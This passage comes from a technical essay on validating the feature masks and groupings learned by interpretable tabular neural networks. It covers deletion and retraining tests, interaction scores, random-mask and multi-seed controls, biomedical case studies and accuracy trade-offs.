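Hide&Seek can also leak hidden information more directly, because its masks are continuous. It counts a feature as selected if its weight is above 0.5, so a feature with a weight of 0.4 counts as hidden. But the predictor still receives 0.4x + 0.6x̂, which has a correlation of about 0.55 with the true value x.

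Vandenhirtz and Vogt demonstrated this problem in COMET, an image classifier with continuous masks. They inverted its masks, so that the supposedly unimportant parts of each image stayed bright and the important parts became dim. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.1%, compared with 94.4% for the original masks, so the classifier could evidently use the dimmed parts. For Hide&Seek, a simple check is to round the mask weights to 0 or 1 and measure accuracy again. If accuracy falls sharply, the predictor was probably using features the mask was supposed to hide.

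## Checking masks against the trained model and across retraining

Nobody knows the correct feature groups for a real table, but anyone with the trained network can experiment on it by changing its inputs, replacing its learned masks with random ones, or retraining it from new starting values. Changing the inputs requires only extra predictions, while the other checks require new training runs, so it makes sense to start with the inputs.

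### Deleting the selected features

A deletion test measures how strongly the output depends on the features that a mask selects:

1. Take rows that the network did not train on and record its output for each.
2. In each row, replace the selected features with values from another row chosen at random, and record how far the output moves.
3. Restore the row, replace equally many features chosen at random from the whole table, and record the change again. Repeat this with many random choices.
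4. Compare the average changes.

Replacing the selected features should change the output clearly more than replacing random ones. With per-row masks, the new values can also change the mask, so the test can be run with the mask recomputed, which tests the whole network, or with the old mask kept, which tests only the predictor. If the output changes much more when the mask is recomputed, the replaced features matter partly because they affect which other features the mask selects.

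The change in a model's output is a better measure of whether it depends on a column than the loss of accuracy. Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Alignment with Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, measured both on models pretrained for tables. They added up to seven irrelevant columns for every original one and recorded the fall in R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. They then shuffled one irrelevant column and recorded how far the predictions moved. On 42 real datasets, with the most columns added, the median R² fell by 0.071 for a model called TabDPT and by 0.001 for TabPFN v2. Zhao and colleagues point out that this gap alone does not show that TabDPT's predictions depend on the added columns. The shuffling test shows that they do, because it moved TabDPT's predictions more than 8.5 times as far as TabPFN's.

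The same measurement also works for columns that a mask drops. Shuffling such a column should leave the output unchanged. If the output changes, the column reaches it by another route, such as a shortcut in a DANet or the selector in TabNet.

*Soft Gates for Sharp Experts in Tabular Representation Learning* used deletion tests to check whether the feature weights in its Sparse Feature Routing Network are faithful, and reports that comparisons with random baselines confirmed that they are. This rules out weights unrelated to the output, but random baselines are easy to beat. If exactly three of the network's 14 features mattered, all equally, three random features would include 0.64 of them on average, so weights that picked out only one of the three would already do better than chance. A harder baseline is a list of features chosen without using the network, such as those most correlated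 with the target.

### Retraining after a deletion

The usual objection to deletion tests is that they create rows unlike the training data. If a test gives a tall adult the weight of a small child, the network's output may change only because the training data contained no such patient.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested an image classifier that got 76.68% of ordinary images right. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the damaged images being unfamiliar to the first network, not from the lost information.

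Their remedy is to remove the supposedly important features from both the training and the test data, train a new network from scratch, and measure its accuracy. Three common ways of rating pixels by importance all seemed to work without retraining, but after retraining, removing their top-rated pixels hurt accuracy less than removing random ones.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 altered datasets. In *ProtoGate*, Jiang, Margeloiu and colleagues (2024) describe the equivalent for tables, which is to retrain without each feature in turn and correlate the losses of accuracy with the importance scores. They decided against it because their widest dataset has 5,966 features, so a single round would take 5,966 training runs. Testing groups takes fewer runs, because one can remove a whole group at a time. Five groups with five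 repeats take 25 runs, plus another 25 for random groups of the same sizes.

Suppose a mask keeps height in centimetres and drops height in inches. If we remove the first column and retrain, the new network can switch to the second, and the selected feature will seem not to have mattered. Hooker and colleagues therefore advise that, before retraining, we also remove the columns the original model ignored. This doesn't help if the mask kept both copies, because accuracy may not fall until both are gone. If masks differ between rows, the pattern of replaced values can also leak the label to the new network.

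*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the method's scores have a persistent "blurriness bias". Table columns have no spatial neighbours to blur together, so this bias may matter less for tables than for images.

A more basic limitation is that the retrained network is not the one whose mask we wanted to check. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the method measures a series of new models, so it shows which features matter in the dataset more than which ones a particular model uses. A small test by Hooker and colleagues illustrates the difference. They generated 16 columns that all contained the same random noise, and only four also contained a signal about the label. A linear model quickly lost accuracy when they removed the other twelve columns without retraining, but with retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they began removing the four informative columns.

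The fitted model does use the twelve columns, although Hooker and colleagues treat the first result as a mistake because those columns have no information about the label. The columns measure the disturbance, so the model can subtract it from the informative columns. The test without retraining correctly showed what this model uses, while the test with retraining correctly showed that four columns of the data are enough. Checking whether a mask describes its own network should therefore be done without retraining, using replacement values that could plausibly occur together with the rest of the row.

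CompFS makes this easier because it opens and closes its gates at random during training and fills dropped columns with their means, so a row with a few columns set to their means resembles its training data. The resemblance is weaker for columns whose selection probability is close to 1, because their gates hardly ever closed late in training. A DANet is not trained on rows with columns replaced in this way.

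### Testing a pair of features

Deletion shows whether the output depends on a feature, but not whether the network uses two features together. For this we can apply the four-point check for additivity to the trained network f, starting from a real row x. The score for features i and j is

f(x) − f(x with i replaced) + f(x with both replaced) − f(x with j replaced).

Take f = x₁x₂ + x₃ at the row (2, 3, 1), with zeros as replacements. The output for the unchanged row is 2 · 3 + 1 = 7.

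| Pair | First feature replaced | Second feature replaced | Both replaced | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 6 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 − 1 − 6 + 0 = 0 |

The score of 6 equals the product's contribution. Replacing either x₁ or x₂ alone changes the output by 6, so a deletion test would count the product twice.

Two features with additive effects always score zero, but features that interact can also score zero on a single row. At (0, 3, 1), for example, x₁ already equals its replacement, so its score with x₂ is zero. Scores can also cancel when averaged across rows, since (2, 3, 1) gives 6 and (−2, 3, 1) gives −6. It is therefore best to average the absolute scores over many rows and several replacements. For a classifier, f should again be the log-odds.

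Trained networks rarely produce scores of exactly zero, so a natural baseline for pairs of features that share a mask is the scores of pairs that don't. In CompFS and NIT, two features with no group in common must score zero before the final transformation, apart from rounding, and any other result points to an error in the code. In a DANet, high scores between masks would show that later layers mix the groups. Within a mask, the scores show which features interact and which are only added.

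The test takes little compute for small groups. Because pairs share many of the same evaluations, testing all ten pairs in a group of five features takes 16 predictions per row. Testing every pair in a table takes 1,486 predictions per row with 54 columns and about two million with 2,000. For a table with 2,000 columns, one would therefore test only the pairs inside the masks and a random sample of the others.

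A high score for every pair in a group of three doesn't show that all three features interact at once. For example, at (1, 1, 1), with zeros as replacements, each pair scores 1 in both abc and ab + bc + ca. A three-way score distinguishes the two functions. It starts with f(x), subtracts the three outputs with one feature replaced, adds the three with two replaced, and subtracts the one with all three replaced. The result is 1 for abc and 3 − 3 + 0 − 0 = 0 for ab + bc + ca.

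With per-row masks, the result of the four-point check again depends on whether the mask is recomputed when a feature changes. In the earlier example, age had a mask weight of zero but changed the weight of capital gain, and the check gave 0.7 with the mask recomputed. If the old mask is kept when age changes, the check gives zero and misses the interaction.

The pair test has the same weakness as deletion, and replacing two features makes the row even less like the training data. The test also describes only the model. If x₁ and x₂ are near copies, a network that computes x₁² and one that computes x₁x₂ make almost the same predictions, but x₁ and x₂ interact only in the second.

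### Comparing learned masks with random ones

Random masks can also pass both tests above. If a network is given random masks that stay frozen while everything else is trained, it can compute only with the features those masks let through. Deleting these features will therefore change its output, and some of them may well interact. To find out whether learning the masks helped, one has to train such a network too and compare it with the learned-mask network on new rows. The random masks should keep as many features as the learned ones.

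Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, ran this control on a language model. This is not evidence about tables: the gates there weight the connections between positions in a text and not the columns of a table. But the result shows what can happen. It uses perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, where lower is better:

| What was trained | Learned gates | Frozen random gates |
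|---|---|---|
| Gates and the rest of the model together | 48.73 | 49.83 |
| Only the gates, on a finished model | 37.29 | 46.86 |

The model without gates reached 37.32. When everything was trained together, learned gates were barely better than random ones. When the same gates were trained on a finished model with its other weights frozen, they did almost no damage. Aquino-Michaels concludes that the rest of the model, which has about 80 times as many parameters as the gates, adapts to whatever gates it has. An experiment on a larger model supports this. Learned gates beat random ones by 31.6 points of perplexity when all the attention layers were frozen, but by only 6.9 points when eight of the model's 28 layers were free to adapt.

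The control can also expose a programming error. In one version, Aquino-Michaels kept only the highest-scoring connections in a way that gave the scores no gradient, so the gates that were meant to be learned were never trained. They reached 71.22, and the random gates reached 71.24.

The result of the random-mask control on a given table probably depends on the network's design. If only four of 500 columns matter and the network has a few small groups, random masks will usually miss the relevant columns, and the rest of the network cannot recover them by adapting. A DANet-20, by contrast, has 55 masks on the raw columns. If each kept ten of 54 columns at random, almost every column would appear in at least one mask, and any given pair would share at least one with a probability of 83%. A DANet with random masks might therefore predict nearly as well as one with learned masks. Because most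 pairs would share a mask by chance, two features sharing one is weak evidence of anything.

If random masks fail only because they miss the relevant columns, beating them isn't evidence for the learned grouping. A stricter control keeps the selected features but shuffles them between groups. For example, if the learned groups are {1,2} and {3,4}, the control fixes the groups as {1,3} and {2,4} and retrains the rest of the network. If the original pairs interact and the network keeps its groups separate until the output, accuracy should fall because the network can no longer compute the products of those pairs. If accuracy stays the same, the data don't support the original grouping over the shuffled one.

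### Training again with new seeds

A mask may outperform its random controls even if the exact features it contains depend on chance. Training the network 10 or 20 times on the same rows, changing only the seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices, can show whether they do.

Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022), in *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, did this with several networks that use masks. Their synthetic table has ten features. The label depends on f₆ in 45% of the rows, on f₁ in 35% and on f₂ in 20%, so they expected the networks to rank the features in that order. They trained each method ten times, and every run reached an accuracy of at least 99.5%:

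| Method | Runs with the expected order | Most common order of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| XTab | 10 | f₆, f₁, f₂ (10 runs) |
| TabNet | 4 | f₆, f₁, f₂ (4 runs) |
| INVASE | 3 | f₁, f₆, f₂ (7 runs) |
| L2X | 0 | f₁, f₂, f₆ (8 runs) |

Some departures from the expected order aren't errors. f₆ is around −10 in the rows where it matters, and f₁ is around 10 in the rows where it matters. A network can therefore check f₁ first, then f₆ in the remaining 65% of rows, and f₂ only in the last 20%. This works as well as checking f₆ first, and f₁ is the most important feature for such a network. But no such rule explains why TabNet also ranked an irrelevant feature above f₂ in three runs. An order can also be stable but wrong. L2X gave the same order in eight runs, with f₂ above f₆, although f₂ matters in fewer than half as many rows.

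XTab, their own method, trains several mask networks from different seeds and averages their parameters. Each of its rankings therefore combines several runs, so we should expect some of its advantage. Averaging wouldn't work for feature groups. If one run has the mask (1, 1, 0, 0) and another has (0, 0, 1, 1) in the same position, their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which contains neither group.

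### Measuring the agreement

*Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data* proposes a score for this kind of stability, InterpreStability. It adds up each trained model's mask weights to get one importance per feature, then correlates the importances for every pair of models. Each correlation is worth 1 point if it is at least 0.9, 0.8 from 0.7 to 0.9, 0.6 from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.4 from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.2 from 0 to 0.3, and none if it is negative. The score is the average number of points, or the average correlation if all correlations exceed 0.9.

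The paper trained nine models on each of three samples from a table of credit-card customers. It compared TabNet with its own modification, which is also called InterpreTabNet but is not the network of Si and colleagues:

| Training rows | TabNet | InterpreTabNet (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,333 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 5,000 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

On the paper's scale, TabNet's stability was low for the two smaller samples and moderate for the largest. This is evidence that relying on a single trained TabNet can be misleading, even for identifying which features matter most.

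The score can rise when a correlation falls. If all 36 correlations are 0.95, the score is about 0.95, but if one of them drops to 0.89, the points system applies and the score rises to 0.99. A single dominant feature can also keep the correlation high when two models use mostly different features. The importances (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1) have a correlation of 0.96, although the models share only one of their three features. The score also doesn't measure changes in the groups. If one run has equal weights on {1,2} and {3,4} and another has equal weights on {1,3} and {2,4}, their importances are identical.

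The Jaccard index avoids the problem of dominant features because it compares the sets of selected features and ignores their weights. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) computed it for lists of 100 features selected from resampled patient records. The most stable method averaged 0.98, or about 99 shared features between two lists. The elastic net averaged 0.69, or about 82 shared features, probably because many diagnoses are correlated. The index needs a baseline too, because any two selections of eight columns from a table of nine score at least 7/9, or about 0.78.

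Groups add a further difficulty, because their order is arbitrary: the first mask in one run may correspond to the third in another. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) had the same problem with features learned inside a language model. It used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one matching, to pair up the features from different seeds before comparing them. The same procedure works for masks:

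1. Compute the Jaccard index between every group in one run and every group in the other.
2. Find the one-to-one matching with the highest total.
3. Divide this total by the larger number of groups.

The group similarity score of Imrie and colleagues is less suitable here because it requires one set of groups to be taken as the truth. If one run finds {1,2} and {3,4} and another finds {1,2,3,4}, the score is 0.5 or 0.25, depending on which run is the reference. One-to-one matching gives 0.25 either way. A simpler alternative, which needs no matching, is to count the runs in which each pair of features shares a group and compare this with the count for random groups of the same sizes.

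Some papers use "stability" in other senses. *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) compares selections from five overlapping parts of the data, so its results also reflect the choice of rows. Any two of these parts share three quarters of their rows, which makes agreement easier than with fresh data. Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger (2021), in *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, call per-row masks stable if similar rows get similar masks, and add a penalty to encourage this. Even a network that fully meets this definition can select different features after retraining.

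It also helps to measure how well the predictions agree across runs. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) trains 20 decision trees with different seeds, compares their structures, and separately checks on 100 new rows whether the spread of the 20 predictions is small relative to the spread of the target. If the predictions of masked networks differ as much as their groups do, the runs have learned different functions, and more data or longer training may reduce the difference. If the predictions agree but the groups don't, several groupings work equally well for prediction, and choosing the most accurate run will not show which one is right.

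## Using masks on real data where the groups are unknown

Researchers who use masks on real data usually justify them by showing that the selected columns agree with earlier studies or expert opinion. This agreement is evidence for a mask only if columns chosen without the mask would agree less.

### Breast-cancer genes in groups

METABRIC is a dataset of 1,980 primary breast tumours. Imrie and colleagues used the activity of 489 genes to predict whether each tumour has progesterone receptors. CompFS, which learns several groups and adds up their contributions, returned five groups of five genes. The equal sizes suggest that the researchers kept the five most probable genes in each group, much as they kept the 15 most probable pixels per group on images of digits. If so, the researchers set the group sizes themselves, and the sizes aren't evidence about the biology.

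| Model | Genes used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 489 | 0.869 |
| STG, one ungrouped selection | 25 | 0.843 |
| CompFS, five groups | 25 | 0.830 |

Dropping 95% of the genes therefore reduced performance only slightly. If the test set had 400 tumours, about a fifth of the data, each AUC would have a standard error of about 0.02, so the gap of 0.013 between STG and CompFS may be due to chance.

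Imrie and colleagues searched the scientific literature to support the groups and found supporting studies for 24 of the 25 genes and for at least one pair of genes in every group. The five groups of five genes contain 50 pairs, and they cite studies for 11 of them. Five of those 11 pairs are in one group, and four of those five include MAPK1.

These counts mean little without the same search on randomly chosen genes, which the paper doesn't report. The panel's 489 genes were already selected from about 20,000 in the human genome, probably with cancer in mind. If the literature links 95% of the panel to breast cancer, 25 genes drawn at random from it would include about 24 with support. If a determined search finds a connection for one random pair in five, 50 random pairs would yield about ten, so finding 11 is no evidence for the grouping. Finding 11 would be strong evidence if the search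 connects only one random pair in 50, because about one would then be expected by chance.

A stricter control is to take the same 25 genes and search the literature for connections between those in different groups. The genes form 300 pairs, 250 of them across groups. If the search found connections for about 55 of those 250, the rate would be 22%, the same as within the groups, and the literature would not support the grouping. The person searching shouldn't know which pairs share a group, because they might search harder for connections they expect to find.

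Several of the references also report a different relation, that proteins act on one another in a cell, whereas CompFS is meant to group genes whose joint effect on the log-odds isn't additive. CXCR1 and the protein that PSENEN encodes interact in a cell, but the activities of the two genes could still contribute additively to the log-odds. The link between BMP6 and SMAD3 is even looser, since BMP6 encodes a member of the TGF-β protein family and TGF-β activates SMAD3.

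Some of the 25 genes may also be stand-ins for correlated genes in the panel, since CompFS made many false discoveries on its task 4, where the inputs were correlated. Imrie and colleagues write that experts must verify both the features and their interactions.

Their test on images of handwritten digits also lacks a random baseline. A classifier labelled between 72% and 81% of images correctly from any one of four groups of 15 pixels, and 95% from all four. It did badly on different digits with each group, which Imrie and colleagues take as a sign that the groups contain distinct information. Four random sets of central pixels might well show the same pattern.

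### Six rankings of the same genes

Another way to support a selection is to compare several methods on the same data. Ellinson and colleagues compared six methods, including SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Their data covered 572 breast tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas, each belonging to one of four molecular subtypes. They used only 100 of the 17,814 genes to reduce overfitting, and ranked these genes by each method's average mask weight, importance score or selection frequency.

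| Method | Rank of ESR1 | Rank of CCNB2 | Gene in third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 1 | 2 | STATH |
| INVASE | 2 | 1 | ZNF775 |
| REAL-X | 1 | 2 | NUP210 |
| SHAP | 1 | 2 | C6orf15 |
| LIME | 5 | 7 | C6orf26 |
| L2X | Below 10 | Below 10 | TMEM52 |

ESR1 encodes the oestrogen receptor, which doctors already use to classify breast cancers. Its high rank is a useful positive control because it shows that most of these methods can find a strong, known signal. It is much weaker evidence that the methods are right about the other genes.

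The four lists that agree on the top two genes, ESR1 and CCNB2, differ from third place on. Any two of them share one to four of their remaining eight genes, with an average of 2.7. Two random sets of eight from the other 98 genes would share 0.65 on average, so the agreement is better than chance, but most of each list depends on the method. STATH has an average mask weight of 0.83 in Hide&Seek and appears in no other method's top ten.

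Even where the methods agree, their results aren't independent evidence, because all six used the same tumours. A gene that differs between subtypes by chance in this sample can rank highly in all six. C6orf26 is in five of the six top tens, as many as ESR1, and testing whether it belongs there would require new tumours. Ellinson and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found ESR1 and CCNB2 important, but it analysed the same 100 genes.

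L2X selected each of its top ten genes for between 58% and 64% of the tumours. With 100 test tumours, each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the differences are too small to rank the genes reliably.

Averaging also removes the main advantage of per-row masks, because a gene that is decisive for one rare subtype gets a low average.

### TabNet on prostate-cancer variants

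*Prostate-VarBench* makes the stronger claim that masks provide a rationale for each case that doctors could review. Its TabNet classifies genetic variants as benign, pathogenic or uncertain. Two columns of database identifiers together received 31.5% of the importance, and the class predicted by AlphaMissense, an AI model that rates mutations, received 12.8%. The paper concludes that the column ranking agrees with clinical guidelines for interpreting variants.

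The origin of the labels suggests a simpler explanation. Only 40.5% of the variants have a label from ClinVar, a public archive of expert classifications. Another 43.3% get their label from AlphaMissense's prediction, and the remaining 16.2% from a severity rating called IMPACT. AlphaMissense's class and IMPACT are also input columns, so for 59.5% of the variants the network could learn to derive the label from the input that determined it. The paper acknowledges this problem for AlphaMissense.

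A mask that highlights AlphaMissense may therefore describe the network correctly without being evidence of clinical reasoning. The identifiers could matter for a similar reason if variants in certain databases tend to get their labels from a particular source. The four prostate biology columns received only 2.5% of the importance, compared with the 7.1% they would have received under an equal split among all 56 columns.

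The researchers' checks concern the predictions. They removed a column that contained the clinical classification itself, which lowered accuracy from 98% to 89.9%. They also kept variants from appearing in both the training and test data, and compared TabNet with five other models. For the masks, they report no deletion test and no comparison between training runs, and they leave expert review to future work.

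The three-fold cross-validation had already produced several trained networks, so comparing their masks would have required no extra training. Another test that would take little compute is to retrain without the AlphaMissense and IMPACT columns and compute the importances only for variants with ClinVar labels.

### When checks disagree

Different checks can favour different masks. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) compared ten ways of explaining the same model on ten real datasets, including selectors trained with L2X, INVASE and REAL-X. REAL-X ranked first, with a correlation of 0.534, when they replaced features with their means in order of importance and measured how consistently the probability of the predicted class fell. But it ranked last when they trained a simple classifier on the selected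 features and measured how often the classifier's predictions matched the model's. They matched 50.0% of the time for REAL-X and 88.6% for the best method.

A less accurate model can also do better on such checks. Eisenberg and colleagues' model applies one linear rule to all rows and adds a correction for each row. Removing the correction lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 76.1% but improved the results of both checks. Reporting only the most favourable check, or leaving out the accuracy, can therefore make a poor explanation look good.

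### The cost in accuracy

Chen and colleagues ranked DANets in 2021 against the boosted trees and tabular networks of the time. That ranking is a poor guide to what a user gives up by choosing DANets now, because two important kinds of competitor came later. TabM trains many small networks together, with most of their weights shared. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICLv2 are pretrained and can predict on a new table without further training.

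Recent benchmarks don't fully answer the question either. *TabFlex* (2025) still included DANets, STG and TabNet among its baselines. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on biomedical data, none of which had learned sparse masks, and ranked 21 of them on 94 datasets. The normalised score in the table is 1 for the best model on a dataset and 0 for the worst.

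| Model | Type | Average rank | Average normalised score | Seconds to predict 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 8.0 | 0.836 | 24.2 |
| TabM | Neural network | 8.2 | 0.861 | 0.42 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 9.1 | 0.823 | 0.05 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 10.5 | 0.796 | 0.08 |
| MLP | Ordinary network | 10.6 | 0.803 | 0.40 |
| Lasso | Sparse linear model | 11.4 | 0.758 | 0.005 |

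TabICLv2, TabM and CatBoost are among the ten best-ranked models, which do not differ significantly. Eisenberg and colleagues found a clearer difference on four general benchmarks with at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, where TabICLv2 beat CatBoost by 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points. *FlexTab* (2026) also ranks TabICLv2 and a newer version of TabPFN as the top two models on 87 mostly numerical datasets.

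*LassoFlexNet* (Lui, Chi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that a sparse network can perform about as well as boosted trees. The network gives each column its own learned encoding and a switch that can turn the column off. A lasso-like penalty controls the switches, and training removes columns gradually. On 52 datasets, LassoFlexNet matched or beat the leading tree-based models, with relative gains of up to 10%. If it roughly matches CatBoost, it might trail TabICLv2 by one to three percentage points on small tables, but this is a guess based on different datasets.

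LassoFlexNet selects single columns, so its switches don't produce feature groups. All rows share the same switches, which show which columns the network can use for any loan applicant. Some of these columns may not have affected a particular applicant's result, so the switches don't support the claim in the lay summary of *LassoFlexNet* that users can see exactly which columns drove each prediction.

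There are few direct comparisons between other models and the networks whose masks people read as groups. On the prostate variants, TabNet's balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, was 89.1%, compared with 90.6% for XGBoost. On METABRIC, CompFS had an AUC 0.039 below that of an ordinary network. Neither comparison included TabM or a foundation model.

How much performance drops when columns are removed also depends on how well a method chooses which to keep. In *Strategic Inputs*, Zhao, Liu and Parilina (2025) kept the top 80% of columns for TabM and ordinary networks, using two rankings computed outside the network. On regression tasks, R² stayed fairly stable when the ranking was based on shuffling each column, but often fell by more than 10% when it was based on Shapley values.

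Foundation models depend less on such selection. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, TabPFN's AUC stayed high even when 128 of 512 columns were non-linear transformations of the two informative ones. Someone who wants both accurate predictions and ideas about groups could therefore predict with a foundation model and look for groups with a masked network. The masks would then explain only the masked network, not the foundation model's predictions that people act on.

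### What to report

Readers can judge a group found on real data only if they know how the researchers obtained it. A report on masks should state:

- The type of mask: whether all rows share it or the network computes it for each row, and whether features from different masks can interact later in the network.
- The threshold for counting a feature as selected, whether the researchers chose it before looking at the groups, and how the groups change at nearby values.
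- The number of seeds, and how often each reported pair shared a group. With ten columns and two separate groups of two, random groups would put height and weight together in about one of 20 runs, so 17 of 20 would be strong evidence of a stable pair.
- The correlations between inputs, especially between each selected column and the unselected columns that could replace it.
- The baselines: the accuracy of a current model without masks and of the same network with random masks. If the literature supports the groups, the report should also give the result of the same search on random groups.
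- All the checks and their results, including those that the masks failed. For per-row masks, these should include a test for leakage.
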